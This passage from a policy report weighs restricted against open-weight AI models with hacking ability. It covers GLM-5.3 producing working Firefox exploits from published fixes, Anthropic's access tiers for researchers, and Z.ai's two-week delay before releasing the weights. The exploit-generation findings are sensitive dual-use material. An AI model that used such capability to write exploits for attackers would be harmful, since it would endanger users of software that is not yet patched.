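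An attacker may also be able to exploit a flaw with a weaker model once the fix is public. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested GLM-5.3 on security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to Firefox users. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the model produced working exploits for six releases for roughly $1,000 each. A restricted model can help Mozilla find a flaw that GLM-5.3 might have missed, but that head start protects users only if the fix reaches them quickly after it becomes public.

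The interval begins again with each stronger model, so defenders with Mythos 5.2 can now search for flaws that today's open-weight models would probably miss. But maintainers still repairing the flaws found in April would have to start on those too. According to CyberScoop, three security organisations wrote in a joint report that companies were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term because attackers with AI would find and exploit flaws faster than defenders could patch them.

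### Who loses when access is restricted, and when it is open

Independent researchers find many serious flaws, but Anthropic doesn't let them apply for Red Team Access as individuals. They can use Defense Access to confirm vulnerabilities, which covers a good deal of ordinary bug hunting. Anthropic reserves exploit development for organisations. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or record must, among other things, have been registered for at least a year and employ at least two certified testers. A researcher working alone can't meet that standard, however talented and honest. In December, Anthropic said reviews for Red Team Access were taking longer than the two-week target because of high demand.

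Small open-source projects have fewer specialists to spare for applying for access, though their maintainers can apply as individuals. Anthropic has tried to help open-source developers with a $35 million fund of Claude credits, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026).

Z.ai presents its models as an alternative to restricted ones. According to the journalists Baptista and Chen, it argues that small security teams and open-source developers should also have advanced tools, rather than a few companies controlling them. Open weights also let defenders keep confidential code on their own computers, and no foreign government can order the model withdrawn. Fasano and colleagues accept that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 can help people secure their systems. With 320 billion parameters, it is too large for an ordinary laptop, but a small team can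 rent a computer that runs it.

Open release gives attackers the same advantages. Z.ai itself thought GLM-5.3 dangerous enough to withhold the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested it, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this short delay with the lasting registration requirements at OpenAI and Anthropic. Two weeks was long enough to test the model but too short for anyone to repair thousands of flaws.

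Some observers think the debate about restricting access is already out of date. In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that nobody could confine these abilities to well-meaning users any longer. He therefore agreed with the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand that organisations needed to prepare. He was right that a restriction can't last, but the best open-weight model was then still several months behind the restricted models, and some of Glasswing's partners were using those months to fix their products.

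After a series of serious flaws in October, Lambert reconsidered his view of the danger from open-weight models in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). He thought the risks had started to appear, but he also took reports of overstretched emergency teams as a sign that defenders were responding. Neither observation shows how much open weights contributed, because attackers could have found the October flaws with a closed model or without AI.

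The two policies also differ in how easily a company can correct a mistake. A researcher whom Anthropic wrongly turns down can apply again after seven days, but Z.ai can't recall the copies of GLM-5.3 if it concludes that the model was too dangerous to publish. This is a good reason for caution with a model that is well ahead of everything people can download, but a much weaker reason once they can download an equivalent.
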